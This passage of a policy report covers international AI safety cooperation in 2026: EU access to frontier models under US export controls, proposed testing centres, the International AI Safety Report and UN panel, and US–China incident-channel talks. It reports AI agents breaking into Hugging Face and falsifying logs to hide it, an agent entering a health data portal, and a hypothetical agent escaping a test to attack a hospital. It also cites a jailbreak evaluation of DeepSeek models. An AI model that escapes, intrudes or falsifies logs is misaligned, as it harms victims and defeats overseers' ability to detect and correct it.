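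The Commission can examine Chinese models without a Chinese partner. If the weights are public, it can download them, and the EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk apply to developers of open models too. For a closed Chinese model, China could use its export law to withhold access, as the United States could for an American one.

### What European bodies received in 2026

The EU's access to the year's most powerful models came through negotiation. In April the Commission said it was talking to Anthropic about its cyber models, which were not yet available in the EU, according to RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*. In May OpenAI offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* called the offer welcome but noted that European regulators still depended on companies to volunteer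 access.

On 1 June the Commission reported "productive meetings" with Anthropic. CNA's *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access* reports that ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, was to receive Mythos once the two sides agreed. But Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reports that Anthropic had told the Commission it needed the US government's permission to share the model. Anthropic said this before the export order of 12 June, so the US government seems to have had an informal veto over European access before it claimed the legal power to block it.

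The order stopped the plan. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). He called the cyber risk a shared challenge and said that the Commission was studying the consequences for European users. Virkkunen said that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*). Brussels then raised the matter with the White House. It had some reason for pessimism, since British officials who asked for an exemption had been told there was "zero chance" (The Next Web, 2026, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*).

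Accounts disagree on whether ENISA already had Mythos when the order came. The Next Web reports both that Anthropic was still discussing access for the agency and that the agency was among the users cut off. Shamir (2026) writes in *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* that the EU obtained Mythos about two months after the first American organisations. These accounts probably treat the early June agreement in principle as access. The Commission first confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had a Mythos model.

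That model was Mythos 5, which selected partners had received three months earlier, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Anthropic had released its successor, Mythos 5.1, nine days before. Regnier attributed the access to "constructive engagement" with the company and did not mention the AI Act, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). He added that ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

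Much less is public about national institutes. The Next Web reports that European governments and research institutions, along with NATO, lost access through Project Glasswing in June, but it does not name the governments. No member state's institute has published anything on Mythos comparable to UK AISI's April findings.

Europeans also disagreed about how much the delay mattered. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, did not expect a cyber security "doomsday", because companies were already finding and fixing flaws with weaker models. Aura Salla, a Member of the European Parliament, argued that Europe was better off without models that had such weak safeguards. Shamir, an analyst at RAND Europe, thinks the short-term harm was small but the long-term harm could be large, because defenders need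 strong models to find flaws before attackers do.

He suggests that Europe build data centres that American developers need, so that cutting Europe off would be expensive. This might give companies a reason to lobby for European access, but it would not give Europe control, since the June order applied even to foreigners working in Anthropic's American offices. Washington could restrict a model running on servers in Europe just as easily.

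### Plans for a European testing centre

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026, states that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. The Commission plans to launch a call for a European evaluation centre, which it wants to support from 2027. The centre must cover cyber security and could also study risks in biology. It would give the AI Office and developers the option of using a European outside evaluator.

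ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are also preparing a secure platform for trying out AI in cyber defence, due by the end of 2026. Participants would bring their own access to each model, use their own tools and pay their own costs. A power company could use the platform to learn whether a model can find flaws in its network, but the platform would not assess whether the model complies with the AI Act. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is separately building secure environments to examine the most advanced models itself, and is in contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them.

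To deal with American export controls, the plan promises a "blueprint" for European organisations' access to models, with emergency measures in case a developer or a foreign authority withdraws one. But the blueprint will be guidance, so it will not oblige anyone to share anything. The Commission could use joint procurement to buy access for several member states at once, though a contract with a developer would not replace an American licence.

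### Horizon Europe and Chinese partners

Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, limits Chinese participation but does not ban it. Chinese organisations have generally had to fund their own participation in EU research projects since 2014. The work programme for 2023 and 2024 also excluded organisations established in China from "innovation actions", which bring technology close to the market through prototypes, trials and demonstrations. The exclusion applied to all subjects, including AI.

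The Horizon Europe regulation also lets the Commission restrict individual calls to protect the Union's strategic assets, autonomy or security. The programme for 2026 and 2027 reportedly closed many more projects on sensitive technologies, including AI, to Chinese organisations. The terms vary between calls, so a centre's planners would have to check each one.

The EU and China also had a science and technology agreement, signed in 1998 and renewed several times. It was due to expire at the end of 2024 and appears to have lapsed. The two sides had been negotiating a "roadmap" for future cooperation, but they disagreed over intellectual property and over whether European researchers had equal access to Chinese programmes and data. Without the agreement, a new centre would have no obvious legal framework to build on, though joint research would not become illegal. The agreement never guaranteed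 grants, and the joint research that the two sides promoted most actively was on food, agriculture, climate and biodiversity, not AI.

Research-security reviews are a further obstacle. In May 2024 the EU's member states adopted a recommendation that universities and funders assess the risks of foreign partnerships, based on factors such as who the partner is, the technology's possible uses and whether a foreign military might benefit. The recommendation is not binding and does not single out China, but in 2023 the Commission had named AI, semiconductors, quantum technology and biotechnology as the four technologies that most urgently needed a risk assessment. A university that wanted to test AI models with a Chinese institute could therefore expect a thorough review. National practice differs. The Netherlands, for example, has a government advice desk for such cases and has been preparing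 a law to screen individual researchers in sensitive fields.

Neither the Horizon regulation nor the 2024 recommendation has a general exception for AI safety research. The Commission is cautious because China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users makes it hard to rely on a partner's civilian status, and because European companies could lose valuable know-how. Both concerns apply to some safety work, such as methods for finding software flaws, which also help attackers, but they apply much less to a study of whether an open-weight model gives dangerous advice in Mandarin.

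Researchers who object to the restrictions say that broad exclusions treat a public-health specialist much like a weapons engineer, and that vague rules make universities refuse harmless projects to be safe. They also point out that Chinese scientists lead in some fields, so Europe loses knowledge too. The recommendation partly reflects these objections by calling for proportionate, case-by-case decisions, which a ban on a whole class of projects prevents.

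### Paying for a joint centre from EU funds

The EU could most easily fund an EU–China centre through a "coordination and support action", a type of grant that pays for meetings, networks and common standards rather than new technology. The ban on innovation actions would not apply, though the newer restrictions on AI might. The European half could use the grant to develop test methods on open-weight models, while the Chinese half would fund its own work in parallel.

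Pooled funding would be much harder. The Horizon regulation allows the Commission to fund an organisation in a country such as China if its participation is essential to a project. A Chinese institute might qualify because of its knowledge of Chinese models, but the Commission would have to defend sending European research money to China for work on one of the four technologies the Commission considers most sensitive.

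American organisations usually have to pay their own costs as well, with health research as the main exception. An EU–US centre would therefore probably also run on parallel funding. It would face less political resistance in Brussels, because the action plan calls for cooperation with "like-minded partners", but its European testers would still need any licence Washington required.

The Commission could not easily share its legal powers with a joint centre either. It could appoint some of the centre's staff as independent experts for a particular evaluation, but they would have to keep developers' secrets confidential, even from their own colleagues. For a centre with Chinese staff, that would probably limit joint work to open models and published methods. The Commission and the member states could write an exception for that kind of research into the programme that succeeds Horizon Europe,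 which is due to start in 2028.

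## International assessments built on published evidence

Governments can assess AI risks together without an export licence if their experts read published research instead of testing models. The International AI Safety Report and a new United Nations panel both take this approach. It requires no chips or permission from developers, but it is limited to what companies and outside researchers decide to publish.

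### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The International AI Safety Report began at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. The British government, with the support of 28 countries and the EU, commissioned a review of the science on risks from advanced AI and asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, sent the first full edition to a committee of MPs on 29 January 2025 (Kyle, 2025). The second edition came out in February 2026.

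Britain provides the secretariat, which is based in UK AISI, and other governments do not appear to pay into a common budget. The arrangement is cheap, but it leaves the report dependent on one country. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) considered three possible permanent hosts: the network of AI safety institutes, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the International Science Council. None had taken over by the 2026 edition.

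Independent researchers write the text under Bengio's direction. Each participating government nominates one person to an advisory panel, which had members from 30 countries, the EU and the UN for the interim version. Panel members comment on drafts but cannot veto anything, because the British government gave Bengio, as chair, full editorial control. The researchers mark where the evidence is weak or experts disagree. A panel member who still objects can record a dissent, as the Irish representative did in 2024 because he or she found the general tone "excessively negative".

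The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments much more power. Representatives of 195 states approve the summary of each of its reports line by line, and a full cycle takes five to seven years. Governments find it hard to disown a text they have approved this way. But if the United States and China had to agree on every sentence about AI, either could delay publication until the findings were out of date.

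The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, uses only published sources, not all of them peer-reviewed. Pouget and colleagues consider it a limitation that the report has no way to use classified or company data. Relying on published sources also keeps the report legally simple, because the Chinese representative can read every draft without anyone needing an export licence.

### American and Chinese participation

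China and the United States both had representatives on the panel for the 2025 edition, which came out nine days after President Trump took office. China also backed the 2026 edition, but the United States did not. Bengio told *Time* magazine that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to put their government's name to the final version. They gave no public reason. They may have disliked the content, but the administration was also withdrawing from several other international bodies that winter.

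American academics still helped to write the report, and none of its evidence was lost, because American research was available to read whether or not the US government approved. A joint testing centre would suffer much more if the US government withdrew, since it could lose access to American models the same day. The refusal probably reduced the report's influence in Washington, where officials have more power over the leading developers than officials anywhere else.

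### The UN's scientific panel

UN member states agreed in September 2024 to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and the General Assembly settled its terms in August 2025. The panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. It covers only non-military uses and may not tell governments which policies to adopt. Its 40 members serve for three years and are independent of any government, institution or company, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

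The UN secretary-general chose the panel's candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appointed them. No more than two members may have the same nationality, so the United States and China, which develop almost all the leading models, have two each. The panel seems to rely on the UN's existing resources and voluntary contributions, which would be enough to review research and write reports but not to run a laboratory.

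The UN General Assembly approved the panel's appointments in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The two American members could still serve because they sit as individuals and do not represent Washington.

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It covers seven areas, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). Co-chair Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate, explained that the members included only findings with broad scientific consensus (The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026)). The report found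 that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. The panel wants stronger independent evaluation, but Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up with pace of AI development* describes the panel's own role as "scientific rather than regulatory". A fuller report is due in 2027.

In 2024, Pouget and colleagues recommended that UN member states help write a broad, slow report, much as they do for the IPCC, while independent scientists produced a faster one on advanced AI outside the UN. They warned that a purely scientist-led UN process might be less informative about the risks and still fail to win governments over. The UN chose independent scientists anyway, so two groups of them now review overlapping research. Bengio chairs one group and co-chairs the other, which should help them avoid needless contradictions, but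 their agreement would not give governments two fully independent opinions.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The United States did not sign. WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Arab 48 lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian states.

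The tasks that Xinhua reports from the agreement are very general: WAICO is to promote international cooperation and global governance, and to ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair". Chinese President Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to the needs of developing countries. At the same conference he offered them 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, and criticised stretching the concept of "national security" in AI, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi launched in 2023, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*.

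By early December 2026, WAICO had no publicly known budget and had apparently not published any assessment of AI risks. It was unclear how many signatories had ratified the agreement. As host, China could pay for most of the work, which would get the organisation started quickly but make it look less independent.

WAICO could review published research as freely as the UN panel does and test open-weight models, but American developers would need a licence to send controlled models to Shanghai. Two of its founders, Indonesia and Brazil, were among the five countries in BIS's November chip rule. BIS did not mention WAICO, but a government considering membership might wonder whether joining would count against it.

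### Burnham's proposal and the UK AISI letter

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, who had been Britain's prime minister since July, asked other countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. He wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt it at a summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) sets out four aims:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
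- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also offered UK AISI's expertise to other countries and said the institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 met in Miami in December. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed his call.

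The independent checks would go beyond the work of Bengio's report and the UN panel, because nobody can check a developer's safeguards from published papers alone. The announcement does not specify who the experts would be or how they would get access to the models. Foreign experts examining an American model could need a licence under Commerce's June 2026 interpretation. The G20 could avoid this by having each country's experts check that country's developers against a common standard, but other governments would then have to trust the results.

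Burnham based his warning on a four-page letter from UK AISI dated 29 November (AI Security Institute, 2026). The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Their main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable successor, which then builds the next.

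Inc. Russia (2026), a business news site, summarises De Zoete and Burnikell's evidence. In August, Claude models did most of the work on 26 per cent of Anthropic's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing almost six working days' worth of AI labour every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. De Zoete and Burnikell acknowledged that much of this data came from the developers' own measurements. They also said that shortages of computing power and new training data, among other things, could slow progress. UK AISI plans to publish draft voluntary standards on monitoring advanced models, managing their risks and being open about automated research.

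Burnham will find it hard to turn these aims into an agreement. Earlier in 2026, every G20 member, including China and Britain, endorsed the Carolina Principles, non-binding American guidelines that discourage governments from creating new regulatory bodies for AI (Eastland, in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*). The principles also favour closer work between governments and companies on vetting new technology, so Britain could argue that independent testing fits them. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays a Politico report, says the compact needs both American and Chinese consent and that few people yet know what form it will take. Britain was expected to begin private talks in December and to make little public progress in Miami.

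### Why published evidence lags behind the newest models

A new capability can take more than a year to reach the readers of an international report. A developer first uses the model internally. After the release, outside researchers test it and publish their results, and then the report's writers have to read them, agree on a summary and circulate drafts. The writers finished reviewing evidence for the 2025 edition in early December 2024. About two weeks later OpenAI announced o3, which scored much better on several difficult tests, and Bengio had to add a note about it. His team issued two shorter updates in late 2025 to reduce such delays.

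The 2026 edition is a good example of the problem. It reports that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. That is roughly a doubling every seven and a half months. In the month the report came out, UK AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling in under five months, compared with an earlier estimate of eight. It later found that the strongest models released since then were improving even faster, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

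Cyber tasks differ from programming tasks, so this comparison is rough. If the half-hour limit tripled over the next year, it would reach 90 minutes. If it doubled every five months, it would reach about two hours and 40 minutes in the same period. A minister who relied on the older trend until the next edition could therefore considerably underestimate the newest agents, even though the current edition described its evidence correctly.

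Unreleased models make the delay longer. According to Inc. Russia, the UK AISI letter warns that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind the latest encryption standards (Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026)). Experts noted that the attack would need an impractical amount of computing power. Still, reviewers of public research could not have known what these models could do until Anthropic chose to announce it.

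Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly believe that their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. If the companies withhold those models, the public will be safer from misuse, but outside researchers will have even less evidence about the most dangerous systems.

Governments could reduce the delay by requiring developers to publish regular test scores for their internal models. American and Chinese experts could then study the scores together. Developers would have to leave out dangerous details, such as working attacks, and might be tempted to choose flattering tests. A national institute could check the scores of developers in its own country and publish a short verdict, but rival governments would again have to trust it.

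## The US–China government talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments have also discussed the risks of AI directly. Between May 2024 and November 2026, their presidents agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and the two governments started a regular dialogue on AI and promised to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Their published statements do not mention a joint body or budget.

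### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

In November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Washington sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The talks drifted from AI risks to politics and trade, and the Chinese side complained about American restrictions on its AI industry. Export controls therefore hindered the first meeting even though they were not its subject. The governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

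The two presidents had more success with a narrower question, affirming in Lima in November 2024 the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander stress that this was not a formal agreement, and that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. Diplomats negotiated only when and where to announce it. Neither side had to allow inspections, which made the statement easier to agree on but impossible to verify.

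Interest in talks revived in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its first Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software. President Trump visited Beijing the next month. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. China's foreign ministry confirmed only that there would be an "intergovernmental dialogue".

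A Chinese assessment by Fudan University (2026) argued that Trump's visit to Beijing had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists hosted by Stanford University, was more doubtful about the new channels. By July, the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property topped the agenda for Xi's return visit, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese commentators suspected that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing its lead.

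### The September agreement in two versions

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. At preparatory talks the weekend before, the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Khaleej Times, 2026, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*). Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control.

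Each government then published its own account of what they had agreed. The table compares the American text, as Stan and Khaleej Times quote it, with the Chinese text in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
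| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
| Terminology | The two leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

The versions are so similar that officials probably negotiated the wording together and left each side to choose the name. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than humans in almost every field. If Chinese officials took the term in that sense, they could argue that a break-in by an ordinary AI agent was not an "SI incident". The Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, so the difference matters little while the two sides are only talking. A contract to fund a joint centre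 would need a definition that both accepted.

Trump said in November that Xi liked the new term too, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). But Chinese state media still used "artificial intelligence" in their account of the leaders' meeting that week.

Neither text defines an incident or mentions model testing. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough at the summit but valued the new working groups, which could stop disputes from escalating. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wanted a limited dialogue. According to Stan, he wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". An administration with this view would probably insist that a joint testing centre's findings be only advisory,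 even though the centre would not have to govern anyone.

### Shenzhen and the exchange of test methods

Bessent said more about testing in a 10 November speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He described exchanges on how to evaluate advanced models before release and how to preserve human control, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), a news aggregator's summary, reports that he said both sides "expect" to exchange these practices.

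Only the American side has stated this expectation, which is weaker than an agreement. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication and coordination against AI safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese account does not mention test methods. Neither government has said publicly which methods it would share, or whether the other side could try them.

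The White House announced two further results after the meeting, both orally. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

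In Shenzhen that week, Trump had also opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts his position with Xi's. Trump's statements are compatible if he objects to international bodies but not to a deal between the two leading countries. According to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the Chinese trade economist Cui Fan thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. A joint centre could fit that aim if it were limited to safety testing and did not help Chinese developers improve their models.

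Both governments had promised to hold an exchange under the new dialogue in November, but it is unclear whether they did. Neither appears to have published an account of a separate meeting of experts. They may count the Shenzhen summit itself, or talks around it, as the exchange, since Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue.

The presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, July 2026) reported that Washington had cut back the summit's agenda and saw the summit mainly as the setting for that meeting. AI would have to compete with trade for their time, because the trade truce was due to end on 10 January 2027. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group expected both sides to start with something easier than AI or chips, such as farm goods, according to The Straits Times'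 *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the newspaper that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents. By early December, the AI talks had not produced such an institution.

### How an incident channel would work

If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American servers and might think Washington had ordered it. A quick message could explain that the attack was an accident and help the hospital stop it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people have compared the planned channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War.

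Similar accidents have already happened. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the platform Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal, according to VOA.

Paul Triolo, a technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that the channel would first need each government to require its own companies to report serious incidents, because Washington can't warn Beijing about an accident it doesn't know about. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, but the reports go to the state's emergency office and the normal deadline is 15 days. China requires network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours. That rule would probably cover an attack on a hospital, but not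 a near miss inside a laboratory.

Even a strict duty to report cannot help until the developer notices the problem. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. In the hospital example, the same delay would have left Chinese officials guessing for a week about who was responsible.

The governments must also agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo suggests a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that entered a Chinese university's website and changed nothing would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. The lower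 threshold would let both sides learn from small failures, but it would also require American companies to reveal more of their mistakes to a rival government.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government is unlikely to announce its own attack, but it could warn the other side about attacks by criminals. She thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

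Triolo expects each government to need technical staff to judge whether an incident meets the threshold. These staff could work in an existing AI safety institute or a new regulator. In the United States, CAISI would be an obvious choice, though it is small. It is less clear which Chinese body would answer the messages.

The message would have to identify the affected systems, say whether the agent was still active and explain how to block it. Export law should allow much of this. The EAR's controls on technology for intrusion software exempt information exchanged to respond to a cyber incident. But BIS wrote that exemption before Commerce claimed power over whole AI models, so a message that described a model's inner workings could still cause a problem.

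Triolo warns that the channel will last only if both sides protect the sensitive information they receive. They would also have to believe each other, since a government that had ordered an attack could call it an accident. A joint centre could help if its American and Chinese staff examined the logs together. The nuclear notification centres in Washington and Moscow, by comparison, mostly exchange messages, which each side checks by its own means.

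In mid-November, people briefed on the preparations told Reuters that the channel was not yet operating, according to VOA. The governments still relied mainly on direct contact between senior officials. The two September texts recorded an agreement to establish a channel, but after the Shenzhen meeting The Straits Times described only an agreement in principle to "explore" one, with its scope and operation still unclear.

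### What the talks should cover

MacCarthy and Schonander want a modest exchange between technical experts in the two governments. It would cover a short list of risks:

- AI that helps someone carry out cyberattacks.
- AI that makes it easier to build or use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.
- Errors by AI systems that could cause catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure.

Each side would explain how it tests for and reduces these risks, without demanding a concession in return. MacCarthy and Schonander call this approach "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. They would postpone discussion of red lines and limits on releases until the two sides trust each other more, and discuss export controls elsewhere. Such an exchange requires little of either country and could continue through a dispute, because neither has obligations to the other. But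 it gives neither side a way to check what the other says about its models.

Export law would apply to the talks even if export controls were off the agenda, for instance if an American engineer explained the unpublished design of a model's filters. AI risk and export controls also overlap in practice, because Bessent leads the AI talks and his department helped write the November chip rule.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants the talks to achieve more. He favours safety agreements that would probably restrict Chinese AI development somewhat and modestly limit American capabilities too. He would also tighten export controls, and believes that doing so would not rule out cooperation on safety. Like MacCarthy and Schonander, he would keep the controls out of the talks.

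McGuire's plan gives the strongest reason for a joint centre, since each government would want to check that the other was keeping to its limits. It also makes a centre harder to set up, because tighter export controls would restrict which chips and models the centre's Chinese staff could use. McGuire said at a panel discussion that September's limited results might be close to the most that the current relationship allows. He thinks China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation.

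Triolo would concentrate on crisis management. He thinks the governments could define red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, the theft of models and their use by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander consider this too ambitious for the next phase. The incident channel is a small step towards Triolo's plan, but neither government has published any red lines.

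Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to China's security ministry, would start with shared terms for describing risks, without either side sharing its models' parameters. Shared terms are important because, without them, American and Chinese testers could mean different things by "severe risk" and be misled when they compared results. Even graders from friendly countries sometimes disagreed in the international network's joint tests about whether similar answers were harmful. The two sides could agree on terms without giving each other access to any model.

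Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, pursued both export controls and diplomacy. In 2022 he called for the United States to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips, and he later helped prepare the nuclear statement. His record supports McGuire's claim that controls do not prevent every agreement. But the Geneva meeting took place under the same policy, and Chinese anger over the controls helped disrupt it.

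So far the two governments have agreed to something close to MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal, with an incident channel added. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the "low-hanging fruit" was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. The governments can hold that conversation with their existing staff.

### Unequal access to models

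The United States can test many Chinese models without asking anyone, because almost all of China's models have open weights. CAISI published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, after running the weights on its own servers. When testers used a common jailbreak, the safest of the three complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking.

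These results are useful, but CAISI also measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated the Chinese government's political claims. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that American AI was dominant. Chinese officials could reasonably see the evaluation as partly a competitor's review. They might take a weakness in DeepSeek's safeguards more seriously if a Chinese team had also found it using the same test.

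China can't examine the leading American models in this way, because their weights are closed and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its services in China. Since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused to serve majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they are. Chinese testers can download American open-weight models, but these are generally weaker than the closed ones.

The two countries are more equal before a model comes out, because neither government can count on testing the other country's models while their release could still be delayed. CAISI normally gets a Chinese model's weights at the same time as everyone else.

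Releasing open models is also a business decision that Chinese companies could reverse. Alibaba has kept some of its strongest Qwen models closed. MacCarthy and Schonander advise Washington not to use the talks to press China to restrict open models, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to make its industry less competitive. They recommend that the two sides work on making such models safer instead. The United States has its own reason to want safer open models, because the Trump administration encourages American companies to release them too.

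A joint centre that tested only open-weight models would create few licensing problems, but it would mostly test Chinese models. Beijing might object to paying half the costs of a centre that rarely tested the strongest American models. The centre could partly address this objection by testing an American open model for each Chinese one and asking American developers to run the same tests on their closed models.

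### The refused request and the accusations of copying

Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing used the first Mythos model to find and fix flaws in their software. The programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. MacCarthy and Schonander report that a Chinese think tank asked for access to the model and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused.

Sharing the model could be justified on defensive grounds. Chinese hospitals and banks use some of the same software as American ones, and a flaw left unrepaired in China can let criminals into systems connected to the rest of the world. But the same model could have found flaws in American systems before their owners repaired them. Anthropic could avoid this risk by sharing the repairs instead of the model. Published repairs to open-source software reach Chinese users anyway.

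American companies also fear that Chinese developers will copy their models by training on the models' answers, a practice called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Kratsios reportedly made a similar accusation on the government's behalf in April.

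The evidence for these claims comes mostly from the American companies, which compete with the developers they accuse. The American companies can see which accounts sent suspicious prompts, but they have a harder time proving what a developer did with the answers. Protecting intellectual property was near the top of the planned agenda for September, but neither government's text on AI mentions it.

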